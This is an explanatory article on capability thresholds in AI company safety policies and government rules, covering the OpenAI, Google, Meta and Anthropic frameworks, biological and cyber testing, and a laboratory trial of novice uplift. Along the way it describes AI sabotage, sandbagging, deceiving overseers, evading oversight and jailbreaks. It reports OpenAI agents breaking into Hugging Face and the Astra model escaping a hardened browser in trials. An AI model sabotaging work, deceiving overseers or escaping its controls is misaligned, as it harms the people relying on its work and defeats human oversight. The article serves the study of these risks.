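# Capability thresholds for dangerous AI, and how they treat indirect and deceptive harm

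## What is a capability threshold, and what makes a harm direct or indirect?

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which an AI company or a government treats an AI model as dangerous and applies specified duties or safeguards to it. These are mostly large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants, and their makers often learn what a new one can do only by testing it. Companies began publishing safety policies with such thresholds in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies, nine of which contained capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A California statute and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models now call for thresholds too.

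These policies most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Only some cover persuasion, or deception by the model itself. This may be partly because of how thresholds work, and partly because the distinction between harm a model does directly and harm it does through other people is somewhat unclear.

### The if-then structure

A capability threshold is the "if" in a commitment of the form "if a model has ability X, then safeguard Y must be in place." If Y is not ready, the developer waits. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The model crosses the threshold if it can coach a malicious person to the point where he has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer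 may then release the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice. It must also store the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with a copy can run) where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't do both should not deploy the model or even keep it.

A developer testing a new model cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so its testers start with a strictly easier task, such as answering questions about biology and chemistry. If the model answers worse than a person without such a tool, the developer can argue that the model is far from the tripwire and that no new safeguards are required. If the model answers well, the testers can move to more expensive experiments in which novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks, one group with the model's help and one without. The gap between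 the groups is a measure of *uplift*, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of doing something harmful, compared with the tools they would otherwise have. If the gap is large enough to put the model at or near the tripwire, the developer owes both safeguards before release. Being near the tripwire is enough because the tests are only approximations, and a developer can leave itself a buffer by acting early.

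The arrangement appeals both to people who expect dangerous AI models next year and to people who never expect them, because it requires safeguards only once such models arrive. Until then, it requires little more than paying for tests.

People use the term "capability threshold" in different ways. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, for which they put 98 statements to 166 experts in the autumn of 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) defined it in terms of both abilities and adequate safeguards. They warned that other people use the term for the ability alone and regard safeguards as the response to crossing the threshold. The two definitions can give different answers about the same model, since a dangerous but well-guarded model might be below the threshold under the first and above it under the second. Anthropic's policy, as METR quotes it, follows the second, clearer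 usage and lists "Capability Thresholds" separately from "Required Safeguards". Schuett and colleagues use the term "red line" for a level of ability that no safeguard could make acceptable.

### Compute, risk, outcome and capability thresholds

Rule-makers have at least three alternatives to measuring ability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, compares them in its brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025).

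A compute threshold counts the arithmetical operations used to train a model. The best-known American example is in the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (a hundred million billion billion), or with more than a thousandth of that if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The count is easy to make, and a developer can estimate it before training the model. But it is a crude measure of danger, because better training methods let small models do what only large ones could do before, and many large models are harmless. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends using compute as a first filter to decide which models to examine. In a survey by Schuett and colleagues, experts widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a model's risk is unacceptable.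 They were more divided over whether any threshold at all should be based on compute than over any other statement in the survey.

A risk threshold directly limits expected harm, which is likelihood multiplied by severity. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of ten million deaths comes to ten expected deaths a year, and a regulator could decide that ten is too many. An even chance of twenty deaths also comes to ten, so it helps to state likelihood and severity separately, as risk thresholds usually do. Aviation regulators, for example, set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and they have records of how aircraft fail. Nobody has comparable records for advanced AI, so any estimate of likelihood is close to a guess.

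An outcome threshold names a scenario that a model must not enable. Meta's framework is the main example. Its assessors ask whether a model would "uniquely enable" some step towards catastrophe, such as small groups with low or moderate skill consistently carrying out complex biological laboratory procedures. The scenario stays fixed while models change, and a model does not fail merely for having broad biological knowledge.

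Capability thresholds fall between compute thresholds and risk thresholds, and the Frontier Model Forum calls them the most commonly used kind. Testers can measure an ability more easily than they can estimate the probability of a disaster, and an ability is more closely tied to harm than the number of computing operations is. The Forum's brief acknowledges that a capability threshold used alone may miss how people will use a system after its release.

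Every capability threshold reflects a judgement, stated or not, that the risk beyond that level of ability is too high. Schuett and colleagues asked whether capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents outside the private sector averaged about 0.7 and those inside it averaged slightly below zero. This is only one item from a modest sample, but it suggests that people in industry are less keen to tie their thresholds to an explicit statement of how much risk is too much.

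### Capability, propensity and affordances

A bookkeeper who understands accounts well enough to hide a theft has the *capability* to embezzle. Her *propensity* is how likely she is to do it. Her *affordances* are what the firm has given her to work with, such as the bank password, the authority to sign cheques, and the number of clients whose money she handles. The firm can revoke the password in an afternoon, but it can't remove her knowledge and can only guess at her propensity.

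An AI model's capability is what it can do at its best, its propensity is how likely it is to do something it can do, and its affordances are the tools, access, permissions and scale of use that people give it.

A capability threshold measures what a model is able to do and mostly ignores other factors, such as its propensity to do it. This is sensible when someone uses the model as a tool, because the user supplies the bad intention. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, which lowers their propensity to help. But users have found patterns of dialogue that get around the refusals ("jailbreaks"), and anyone who holds the weights can undo the refusal training altogether, as the Carnegie Endowment paper points out. The model's ability remains after such tampering, so it makes sense to base the threshold on it.

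The reasoning is weaker where no ill-intentioned user is involved. Nearly every competent bookkeeper could embezzle, so a firm that treated that ability as a warning sign would have to distrust all its good bookkeepers. Similarly, a model that can write most of a company's software can probably also write software with a hidden flaw, and a threshold set at that ability would catch every useful model. The dangerous model then differs from the others in its propensity to cause harm and the access it has, both of which a capability threshold was designed to leave out.

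### Four routes to harm

A model can contribute to a disaster by helping a willing attacker, as in the weapons example. It can also act autonomously, for instance by breaking into a hospital's network and shutting it down with no person directing the steps. The passage METR quotes from OpenAI's framework covers both cases, with thresholds for what a system might "help someone do" or might do "on its own".

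The third route is harmful manipulation, where a model uses deception or exploitation to change people's beliefs or behaviour in a way that leads to harm. For example, it might persuade patients to stop taking a medicine they need. The last route is sabotage, where a model deliberately corrupts the work, systems or decisions entrusted to it. It might plant a weakness in code it is writing for a bank, or subtly distort the results of a safety test it is helping to run.

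Harm by either of the first two routes is *direct*, because the model helps a willing attacker or carries out the damaging act itself. Harm by manipulation or sabotage is *indirect*, because it comes through people the model has misled or work it has corrupted. Despite what the labels suggest, the two don't differ in how long the path to harm is, or at least that can't be the whole difference.

Rules on dangerous AI treat the weapons case as the standard example of direct harm, even though it takes many steps and a person chooses freely at most of them. The model explains a procedure, and a person reads it, decides to go on, buys equipment, fails, asks again, and after some months may have something he can release. A model that convinces a nurse to give a patient the wrong dose causes harm through a shorter chain, possibly within a minute. The rules also group autonomous cyberattacks with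 the weapons case, though such an attack may involve no human action between the model and the harm.

The difference is more likely to be what the person in the middle knows. The weapon-maker knows what he is making and wants the result, and the model helps him achieve it. The nurse thinks she is treating a patient, and the bank's engineers think the corrupted code they install is sound. In both indirect cases, the people who carry out the harm would stop it if they understood what was going on.

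Uplift is therefore a good measure for thresholds on direct assistance, but a poor one for the purest indirect cases. Testers can measure how much closer a model brings an attacker to his goal. But the nurse has no harmful goal, so it is rather strange to ask how much the model improved her chance of poisoning a patient, compared with the tools she would otherwise have had.

Some cases have features of both direct and indirect harm. A propagandist who uses a model to deceive voters is a willing attacker, and METR likewise describes "advanced persuasion" as models that enable malicious actors to manipulate people on a large scale. But the harm is indirect because it comes through voters who do not know they are being deceived. Testers could still measure the propagandist's uplift much as they would measure a weapon-maker's. Direct harm and the harm that testers know how to measure therefore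 overlap a good deal, but they are not the same.

### From the first frameworks to the Seoul commitments

METR introduced the idea of a company safety policy built on thresholds in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. Its "AI Safety Levels" were loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. OpenAI followed in December with a framework that graded each model low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk. It allowed release only at medium or below and further development only at high or below. OpenAI assigned these grades after accounting for safeguards, so its first framework came closer to the combined usage that Schuett and colleagues later gave their respondents. Google DeepMind's first framework defined levels of capability but let the company choose the matching safeguards case by case.

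The American government adopted similar language in Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, broadly trained model that performs, or could easily be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples of such tasks, on equal terms: making it easier for non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks; and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, so this was strictly a capability threshold.

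In practice, the order did not treat the terms equally. It required companies to report on their models, and a compute threshold determined which models were covered until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. Until official testing guidance existed, companies also had to hand over the results of tests related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. This list did not include deception or the evasion of oversight. In a comment that CNAS (2023) published three days after the order, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called all three of the named risks "somewhat speculative", though he added that early signs in leading models pointed towards such abilities.

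President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). His own order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary review of "covered frontier models", and officials are to decide which models qualify based on their cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That test includes nothing like the earlier order's clause on deception.

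On 21 May 2024, between the two American orders, sixteen companies signed voluntary commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. They included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu, and four more companies signed later. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to explain how it had chosen them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold. Companies could base their thresholds on abilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the setting of use, provided that someone could check whether a model had crossed them. The commitments did not list the harms that needed a threshold, so a company could meet them without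 mentioning manipulation or sabotage.

A day after the companies signed, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union went further on this point. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) names two sources of severe risk: a model's capability to help non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons, and its "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", including by manipulation and deception. Including "propensity" makes sense because a person making a weapon supplies the intention, whereas a model that evades oversight must have some tendency to do so. The ministers also proposed considering a model's reach and the wider system around it, which is close to the meaning of "affordances". However, the passage on oversight covers manipulation only when a model deceives people to escape control.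 It would not cover a model that misled a million voters while remaining under its operator's control.

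## How do AI companies choose which capabilities get a threshold?

The Seoul commitments left each company to decide which abilities were dangerous enough to need a threshold. OpenAI has the most explicit method. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds only for capabilities that meet five criteria. Google, Meta and Anthropic use other methods, but the four companies' lists overlap a good deal. All four have thresholds for biological weapons, and three have them for cyberattacks. They differ most on manipulation and on deception by the model itself.

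OpenAI may change its criteria. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework. A month earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI's unreleased model Astra was nearing the top threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews that a model must now pass at each stage of its development. The latest known version of the framework is from April 2025, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has published the rewritten one.

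### OpenAI's five criteria

A risk must first be *plausible*, meaning that someone can trace a causal path from the ability to a severe harm. In biology, for example, a model might coach a novice, who then produces a known pathogen in a laboratory and releases it. An ability that only sounds alarming, such as a general talent for chemistry, does not qualify until someone explains how it would lead to mass deaths. This criterion is easy to meet because the path must be credible but does not need a minimum probability. The path can also run through people who have been misled.

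It is harder to show that a risk is *measurable*, meaning that OpenAI can build or borrow tests whose results closely track the potential for harm. OpenAI has no firm threshold for nuclear weapons, though they are as severe a danger as any. It doesn't say which criterion they fail, but this is the most likely one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document that explains how the company meets Californian and European law, notes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. A good argument for requiring measurability is that a threshold no one can test for will either never be triggered or be triggered by a guess. But the requirement also makes a company's list depend partly on which tests exist, so the company may leave out a serious danger because it has no test for it.

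OpenAI counts a harm as *severe* only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. An attack on a hospital's computers that killed thirty patients would fall far short. OpenAI says its other safety measures deal with many of these smaller harms, and that it set the bar high to give the worst risks the most attention.

The outcome must also be *net new*, meaning that people could not cause it with existing tools, such as those of 2021, without advanced AI. OpenAI also considers the scale of the outcome, who causes it and at what cost, so a lone graduate with a working biological weapon would be new, even though governments have made such weapons before. The criterion rules out a model that only repeats what a good library offers. In less obvious cases, the answer depends heavily on how narrowly someone describes the outcome.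 For example, fraud is very old, but one small gang defrauding a million people at once might be new.

Finally, the harm must be *instantaneous or irremediable*. People must feel it as soon as the outcome occurs, or it must be inevitable because there is no feasible remedy. A sudden failure of the power grid meets the first condition, and a contagious germ with no vaccine meets the second. Slow harms that a society can correct meet neither. This would often exclude a campaign to shift public opinion, since it takes time and opponents can answer it. Meta uses the same criterion in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and acknowledges that some catastrophic harms will not meet it because they unfold gradually or are partly remediable. It leaves those to its other safety processes.

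None of the five criteria requires harm to be direct. OpenAI's own list includes AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research, because faster research might make AI abilities grow faster than the company could identify new risks or keep control of its systems. Faster research does not kill anyone by itself, and this path to harm is longer and more speculative than the path from a deceived nurse to a poisoned patient. So the criteria can cover harms that are several steps removed, at least when a company thinks the stakes are high enough.

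### Tracked and Research Categories

Capabilities that meet all five criteria become Tracked Categories. OpenAI has three: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It tests for them at each covered release. Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches Critical if it opens a new route to such harm, with no ready precedent. OpenAI must then have safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. In 2025 the company had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, and it promised to halt further development of any such model until it had.

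Research Categories are for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet the criteria. There are five:

- nuclear and radiological weapons
- long-range autonomy, such as carrying out a whole cyberattack with no human direction
- autonomous replication, where a model keeps itself running and acquires resources
- sandbagging, where a model performs differently in tests than in real use
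- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving its overseers

OpenAI gives two reasons for putting a capability on this list. The company may not yet understand the threat well enough to measure it rigorously, or the capability may "not cause direct risks" but could weaken the safeguards against other dangers. The second reason applies most naturally to sandbagging and undermining safeguards, so here the distinction between direct and indirect harm does affect how OpenAI classifies a capability.

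For a Research Category, OpenAI promises to study the threat, develop better tests and publish summaries where it can. It has not set a threshold for any of these five abilities that would require it to hold back a release. The abilities matter mainly alongside the Tracked Categories. For instance, if a model reaches High in cybersecurity and testers find that it can also undermine safeguards, OpenAI has to show that its safeguards would still work.

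A capability can move between the lists. OpenAI's first framework had a single Model Autonomy category, which the company later split. It kept self-improvement as a Tracked Category and moved long-range autonomy and replication to the research list because it thought the threat models for them were immature. Persuasion is on neither list. Anthropic had already made a similar change in October 2024, when it replaced its threshold for autonomous replication with a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing but not automatically to stricter safeguards.

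### How Google, Meta and Anthropic choose

Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, staff identify the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then work out the minimum set of abilities it would need to follow each path. Google calls this minimum a Critical Capability Level. Version 3.1, of April 2026, added a lower tier of Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe. (OpenAI uses "tracked" for its main list instead.) Google's lower tier so far covers two areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that might escape human control.

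Google also sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels, in case a model reaches a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches a critical level, Google must write a safety case, a documented argument that the model is acceptably safe in a given use, before releasing it widely. A model at the lower tier needs only an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards.

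Meta begins with catastrophic outcomes and writes threat scenarios that could produce them. It uses four of the five criteria used by OpenAI, which drew on an earlier Meta framework. Meta doesn't list the fifth, "measurable", separately, but it counts a path as plausible only if its assessors can simulate it, which is much the same requirement.

A model is High risk under Meta's framework if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to any of the scenarios. It is Critical if continued development alone could do so, or if releasing it could "uniquely enable" a scenario and no safeguard would work in the planned setting. The rating therefore depends on how people can access and use the model as well as on what it can do. Meta's testers assume that anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it, so the same model may rate higher as a free download than as an online service with safeguards.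 The rating also depends heavily on what Meta's assessors count as a "substantial" contribution.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, lists four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, possible sabotage by misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and automated research. For each threshold, it separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for every leading developer. Anthropic will not commit to following the recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. In earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic promised to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did.

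The gap between what Anthropic plans to do and what it recommends to the industry grows as models become more dangerous. For known weapons, Anthropic plans to keep at least its present protections, which include filters that block dangerous requests and controls against theft of the weights. It expects these to meet its own recommendation but does not guarantee that they will. For novel weapons, it plans protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider range of uses. But it recommends that the industry make even well-funded attackers unlikely to get past a model's safeguards reliably or to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. That would probably require the fourth security level on the research institute RAND's scale, which Anthropic does not promise for this threshold.

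### How much harm counts as severe?

OpenAI uses a lower severity bar for legal purposes than the one in its *Preparedness Framework*. The legal bar covers any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of losses, in a single incident. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion would be well over the legal bar but far below the framework's.

The other companies are vaguer than OpenAI. Google distinguishes "significant" from "severe" harm, and Meta refers to "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss", but neither gives figures. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean dangers such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and for novel weapons it specifies an event at least as bad as COVID-19. An outsider could check a prediction against OpenAI's numbers, but the other three companies have to decide what counts as severe.

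### Biological and chemical levels

Each biological level specifies whom the model helps, what that person could have done without it, how much the model helps, and how much it does alone.

A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it gives novices, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making a known biological or chemical threat. The comparison is with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's lower level is similar, but the model must significantly help people with a basic background, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to deploy the weapon as well as to make or obtain it.

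Meta's lowest biological outcome is the spread of known, medium-impact weapons to people of low or moderate skill. In one scenario, small groups succeed at complex laboratory work, and in another they make an otherwise weak attack worse. Google defines the actors as having low to medium resources and asks whether the model's help would add to "expected harm at severe scale". This in effect puts a risk threshold inside a capability threshold, though without a number.

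Meta also has a middle step that the other companies lack. It covers well-resourced experts who use a model to produce a known, high-impact agent on a larger scale, or to make a weaker agent as dangerous as the worst existing ones.

The top levels cover experts and novel weapons. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the germs that American health authorities place in their most serious class. A model is also Critical if it can be connected to laboratory equipment and complete the whole process of making a threat with no human involvement, even if the threat is a known, regulated agent.

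Anthropic revised its upper level in May 2026 to describe the threat more precisely. The revised version describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, which would normally have to recruit one of a few hundred world-class specialists to design and deploy a novel weapon. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace that specialist. Meta's top outcome requires less, because the model only has to "meaningfully" speed up a well-resourced group's work on a novel agent.

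OpenAI treats helping an expert as the more serious step, even though there are far more novices. It explains that the two levels concern different risks. Help for novices makes attacks with known weapons more likely and more frequent, while help for experts could lead to a new disease that kills millions and that society has few defences against. A model also needs more knowledge to help an expert, because it must offer something the expert lacks.

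The choice of baseline can greatly change how much danger a model appears to add. Suppose a novice has a 1 per cent chance of success with the tools of 2021, and four successive models raise the chance to 3, 5, 7 and 9 per cent. Each model adds only two percentage points over its predecessor, which a developer could call negligible, but the fourth makes success nine times as likely as it was in 2021. A fixed baseline prevents small increases from adding up unnoticed. OpenAI's baseline is 2021, Google's is a world without generative AI, and the baseline for Anthropic's upper level is a world with only the best models of 2023.

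Google uses a fixed baseline to judge whether a model is dangerous, but once a model has crossed a threshold, Google may consider other companies' models when deciding how to respond. If they have released equally capable models with weaker safeguards, Google's own release probably adds little risk.

### Cyber levels

The cyber levels depend less on whom a model helps than on how much it can do alone. A model with the right tools can carry out every step of a cyberattack itself, while someone who wants to make a poison still has to do laboratory work.

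A model reaches High under OpenAI's framework if it removes the bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out. It could do this by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of security flaws that matter in practice. The main concern is that existing kinds of attack would become easy and common. OpenAI's governance framework describes the same level as substantial help to small organisations, an actor missing from this definition.

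A model reaches Critical if, with suitable tools and no human involvement, it can find "zero-days" (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches Critical if it can invent and carry out a new attack strategy when given only a general goal.

A model can reach High either by automating known attacks or by discovering new flaws. Critical differs from High in how many hardened systems the model can break into and how little guidance it needs, which leaves a lot of room for judgement. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in its post *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach Critical. It said that with the right tools and access, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

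OpenAI also worries that a High-level model that is good at hacking and can act alone for long periods might break out of its restricted test environments or disable the monitoring. OpenAI therefore requires safeguards against the model itself, as well as against malicious users, before it uses such a model widely inside the company.

Google has a single cyber level, which a model reaches if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at a severe scale. Google does not distinguish known attacks from new ones or specify how autonomous the model must be. It recommends only moderately strict protection for the weights of such a model, because it expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage if someone stole them.

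Meta lists three cyber outcomes. The first is breaking into an organisation whose defences are typical of its kind, at much lower cost or in much less time than people could manage without advanced AI. The second is the automated discovery and exploitation of flaws in popular software that would take a team of experts a month or more to find. The third is fraud, extortion and scams on a very large scale. A model might choose the victims, invent a personality, win their trust over a long period and then move the money.

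This third outcome is indirect harm, because the deceived victim makes the payment himself. Meta has nevertheless included it among its firm thresholds, under cybersecurity. It is probably easier to include than political persuasion, since the harm can be measured in dollars.

Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold and does not explain why. The company must publish regular reports on the risks of its models, but the reports only have to cover the four threats in the policy. The company can add others.

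### Which domains have thresholds

In the table below, "binding" means a company has set a capability level and tied its own duties to it, though the company can change both. "Exploratory" means the company names the danger but treats the level or the tests as unsettled. Anthropic's entries cover its own plans, not its recommendations for the industry.

| Domain | OpenAI | Google | Meta | Anthropic |
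|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Binding | Binding | Binding | Binding |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Exploratory | Binding | Outside its three domains | Absent |
| Cyberattacks | Binding | Binding | Binding | Absent |
| Automated AI research | Binding | Binding | Binding, under loss of control | Binding |
| Harmful manipulation | Exploratory | Exploratory | Binding for mass fraud, under cyber | Absent |
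| Sabotage and loss of control | Exploratory | Binding at the lower tier | Binding | Binding, but only to report |

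## How is it decided that a model has crossed a threshold?

Developers rely on tests that are easier than the dangerous task itself, so someone has to judge whether the results mean a model has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, a committee makes that judgment. GPT-6 Astra is a useful example because OpenAI published most of the model's test results in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on its abilities and risks released with it on 3 September.

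### One determination, step by step

The process starts with a threat model, an account of how someone could use an ability to cause severe harm and what currently stops them. For known biological weapons, OpenAI thinks one of the main obstacles is laboratory skill. This includes tacit knowledge, which scientists pick up by doing experiments, and troubleshooting, which is working out why an experiment failed.

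OpenAI then chooses automated tests of that skill and decides in advance what score would suggest that a model may have reached the threshold. It calls this score an *indicative threshold*. For three of its four tests for the High level in biology, it set the score at roughly the level that only the best fifth of human experts reach. For the fourth, which tests tacit knowledge, it used the score that experts would get by giving their most common answer to each question.

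| Test | Indicative score | Astra's score | Astra's score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols (108 questions) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting (60 questions) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

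The last column counts every refusal as a correct answer, because OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous questions and a refusal can look like ignorance. This gives a deliberately high estimate. On the tacit-knowledge test, the adjustment raised Astra's score from well below the line to above it.

The adjustment is one part of *elicitation*, the testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do. OpenAI also tests models at their highest settings, uses versions that rarely refuse, and adds the best available scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps). If OpenAI planned to release a model's weights, its testers would also retrain the model, as someone who downloaded the weights could.

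The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts. SecureBio, a non-profit research organisation, tested Astra before its release. Astra got the highest scores SecureBio had seen on its virology tests, but on a test about human pathogens it did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

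The committee does not have to follow the scores. It also considers how reliable the tests are and makes a "holistic judgment". Astra scored above the line on three of the four tests, so as a precaution OpenAI decided to treat it as High, adding that further laboratory studies might change this conclusion.

Once a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI's staff list the ways its planned release could contribute to severe harm, match safeguards to each one, and report how well the safeguards work. The committee can then recommend release, more testing or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it.

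Developers can also rely on earlier findings. OpenAI says that a smaller model derived from one that stayed below High will ordinarily need no extra safety measures. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic similarly says that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed.

### Why low scores are more informative than high ones

Failing an easier test is good evidence that a model can't do the dangerous task, but passing it is much weaker evidence that it can. For example, a model might find every error in a written lab protocol and still be of little help to a novice who doesn't notice that their cells are dying or who describes the problem badly.

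High scores can also come from memory. ExploitBench is a test in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Astra scored 100 per cent, but OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different, publicly known flaw in the same software and used that instead.

A low score rules out an ability only if the testers got the most out of the model. OpenAI treats every result as a lower bound because users may later find better prompts or build better tools. In one of its cyber tests, Astra took 29 hours to break into a web browser, so testers who had stopped after a day would have recorded a failure.

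OpenAI doesn't apply this logic strictly. Astra fell short on the published-protocols test even after the adjustment for refusals. If a model had to pass that test to be of real help to a novice, the result would have ruled out High. OpenAI treated Astra as High anyway, so it seems to regard each test as evidence rather than a necessary condition.

Deciding what counts as a low score also takes judgement. For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI now uses four tests of whether a model can predict the behaviour of proteins and viruses. Astra was below the indicative score on all four, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. But three of the tests are new, and OpenAI calls setting a score for each of them "difficult". It relied partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

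### A laboratory trial with novices

The most direct public evidence on whether AI helps novices comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use large language models (LLMs) and the internet. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked, which is fairly close to OpenAI's baseline of the tools available in 2021.

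For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks modeled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that biologists use to carry genes into cells. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to work out which materials they needed. The AI models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

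The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the people with AI did (5.2 per cent), compared with five of those with only the internet (6.6 per cent). That difference is far too small to show that AI helped or hindered them.

The researchers had expected many more people to succeed. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results of all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned. It suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have somewhat reduced people's chances of success or more than doubled them, though a modest benefit is most likely. Participants with AI also tended to get further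 through the procedures, even when they didn't finish.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by contrast, reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tests from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The difference suggests that people's ability to answer biology questions is a poor guide to their success in the laboratory. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

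We can't infer from the trial how much a model like Astra would help. The newest models participants used came out in August 2025, during the last weeks of the study. Participants had trouble assembling DNA partly because the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials, and later models may well make fewer of these mistakes. People may also get better at using the models. Participants had only four hours of training, and 40 per cent of those with AI never uploaded an image. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

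The trial also did not cover the whole path to a weapon, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials. Its most lasting finding is probably that strong test scores did not lead to a large benefit for novices in practice. Finding out whether that is still true would take another trial.

Even a precise answer would not settle whether a model is High, because OpenAI's definition requires "meaningful" assistance and gives no number. A model that made success 1.4 times as likely might or might not qualify.

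### Astra and the Critical cyber threshold

Cyber abilities are easier to test than biological ones because testers can let a model attack real software in an isolated environment. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical threshold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* pointed out that this was a preliminary finding and not yet a classification.

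OpenAI nevertheless acted on it straight away. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring Astra's reasoning and actions whenever it used tools. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it said its largest planned training run was still on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August and classified Astra as Critical on 1 September.

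In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI based the classification on automated tests and expert-supervised trials. Because of the doubts about ExploitBench, OpenAI built a version with 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two previously unknown flaws. In the expert-supervised trials, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system, starting from an ordinary user's account.

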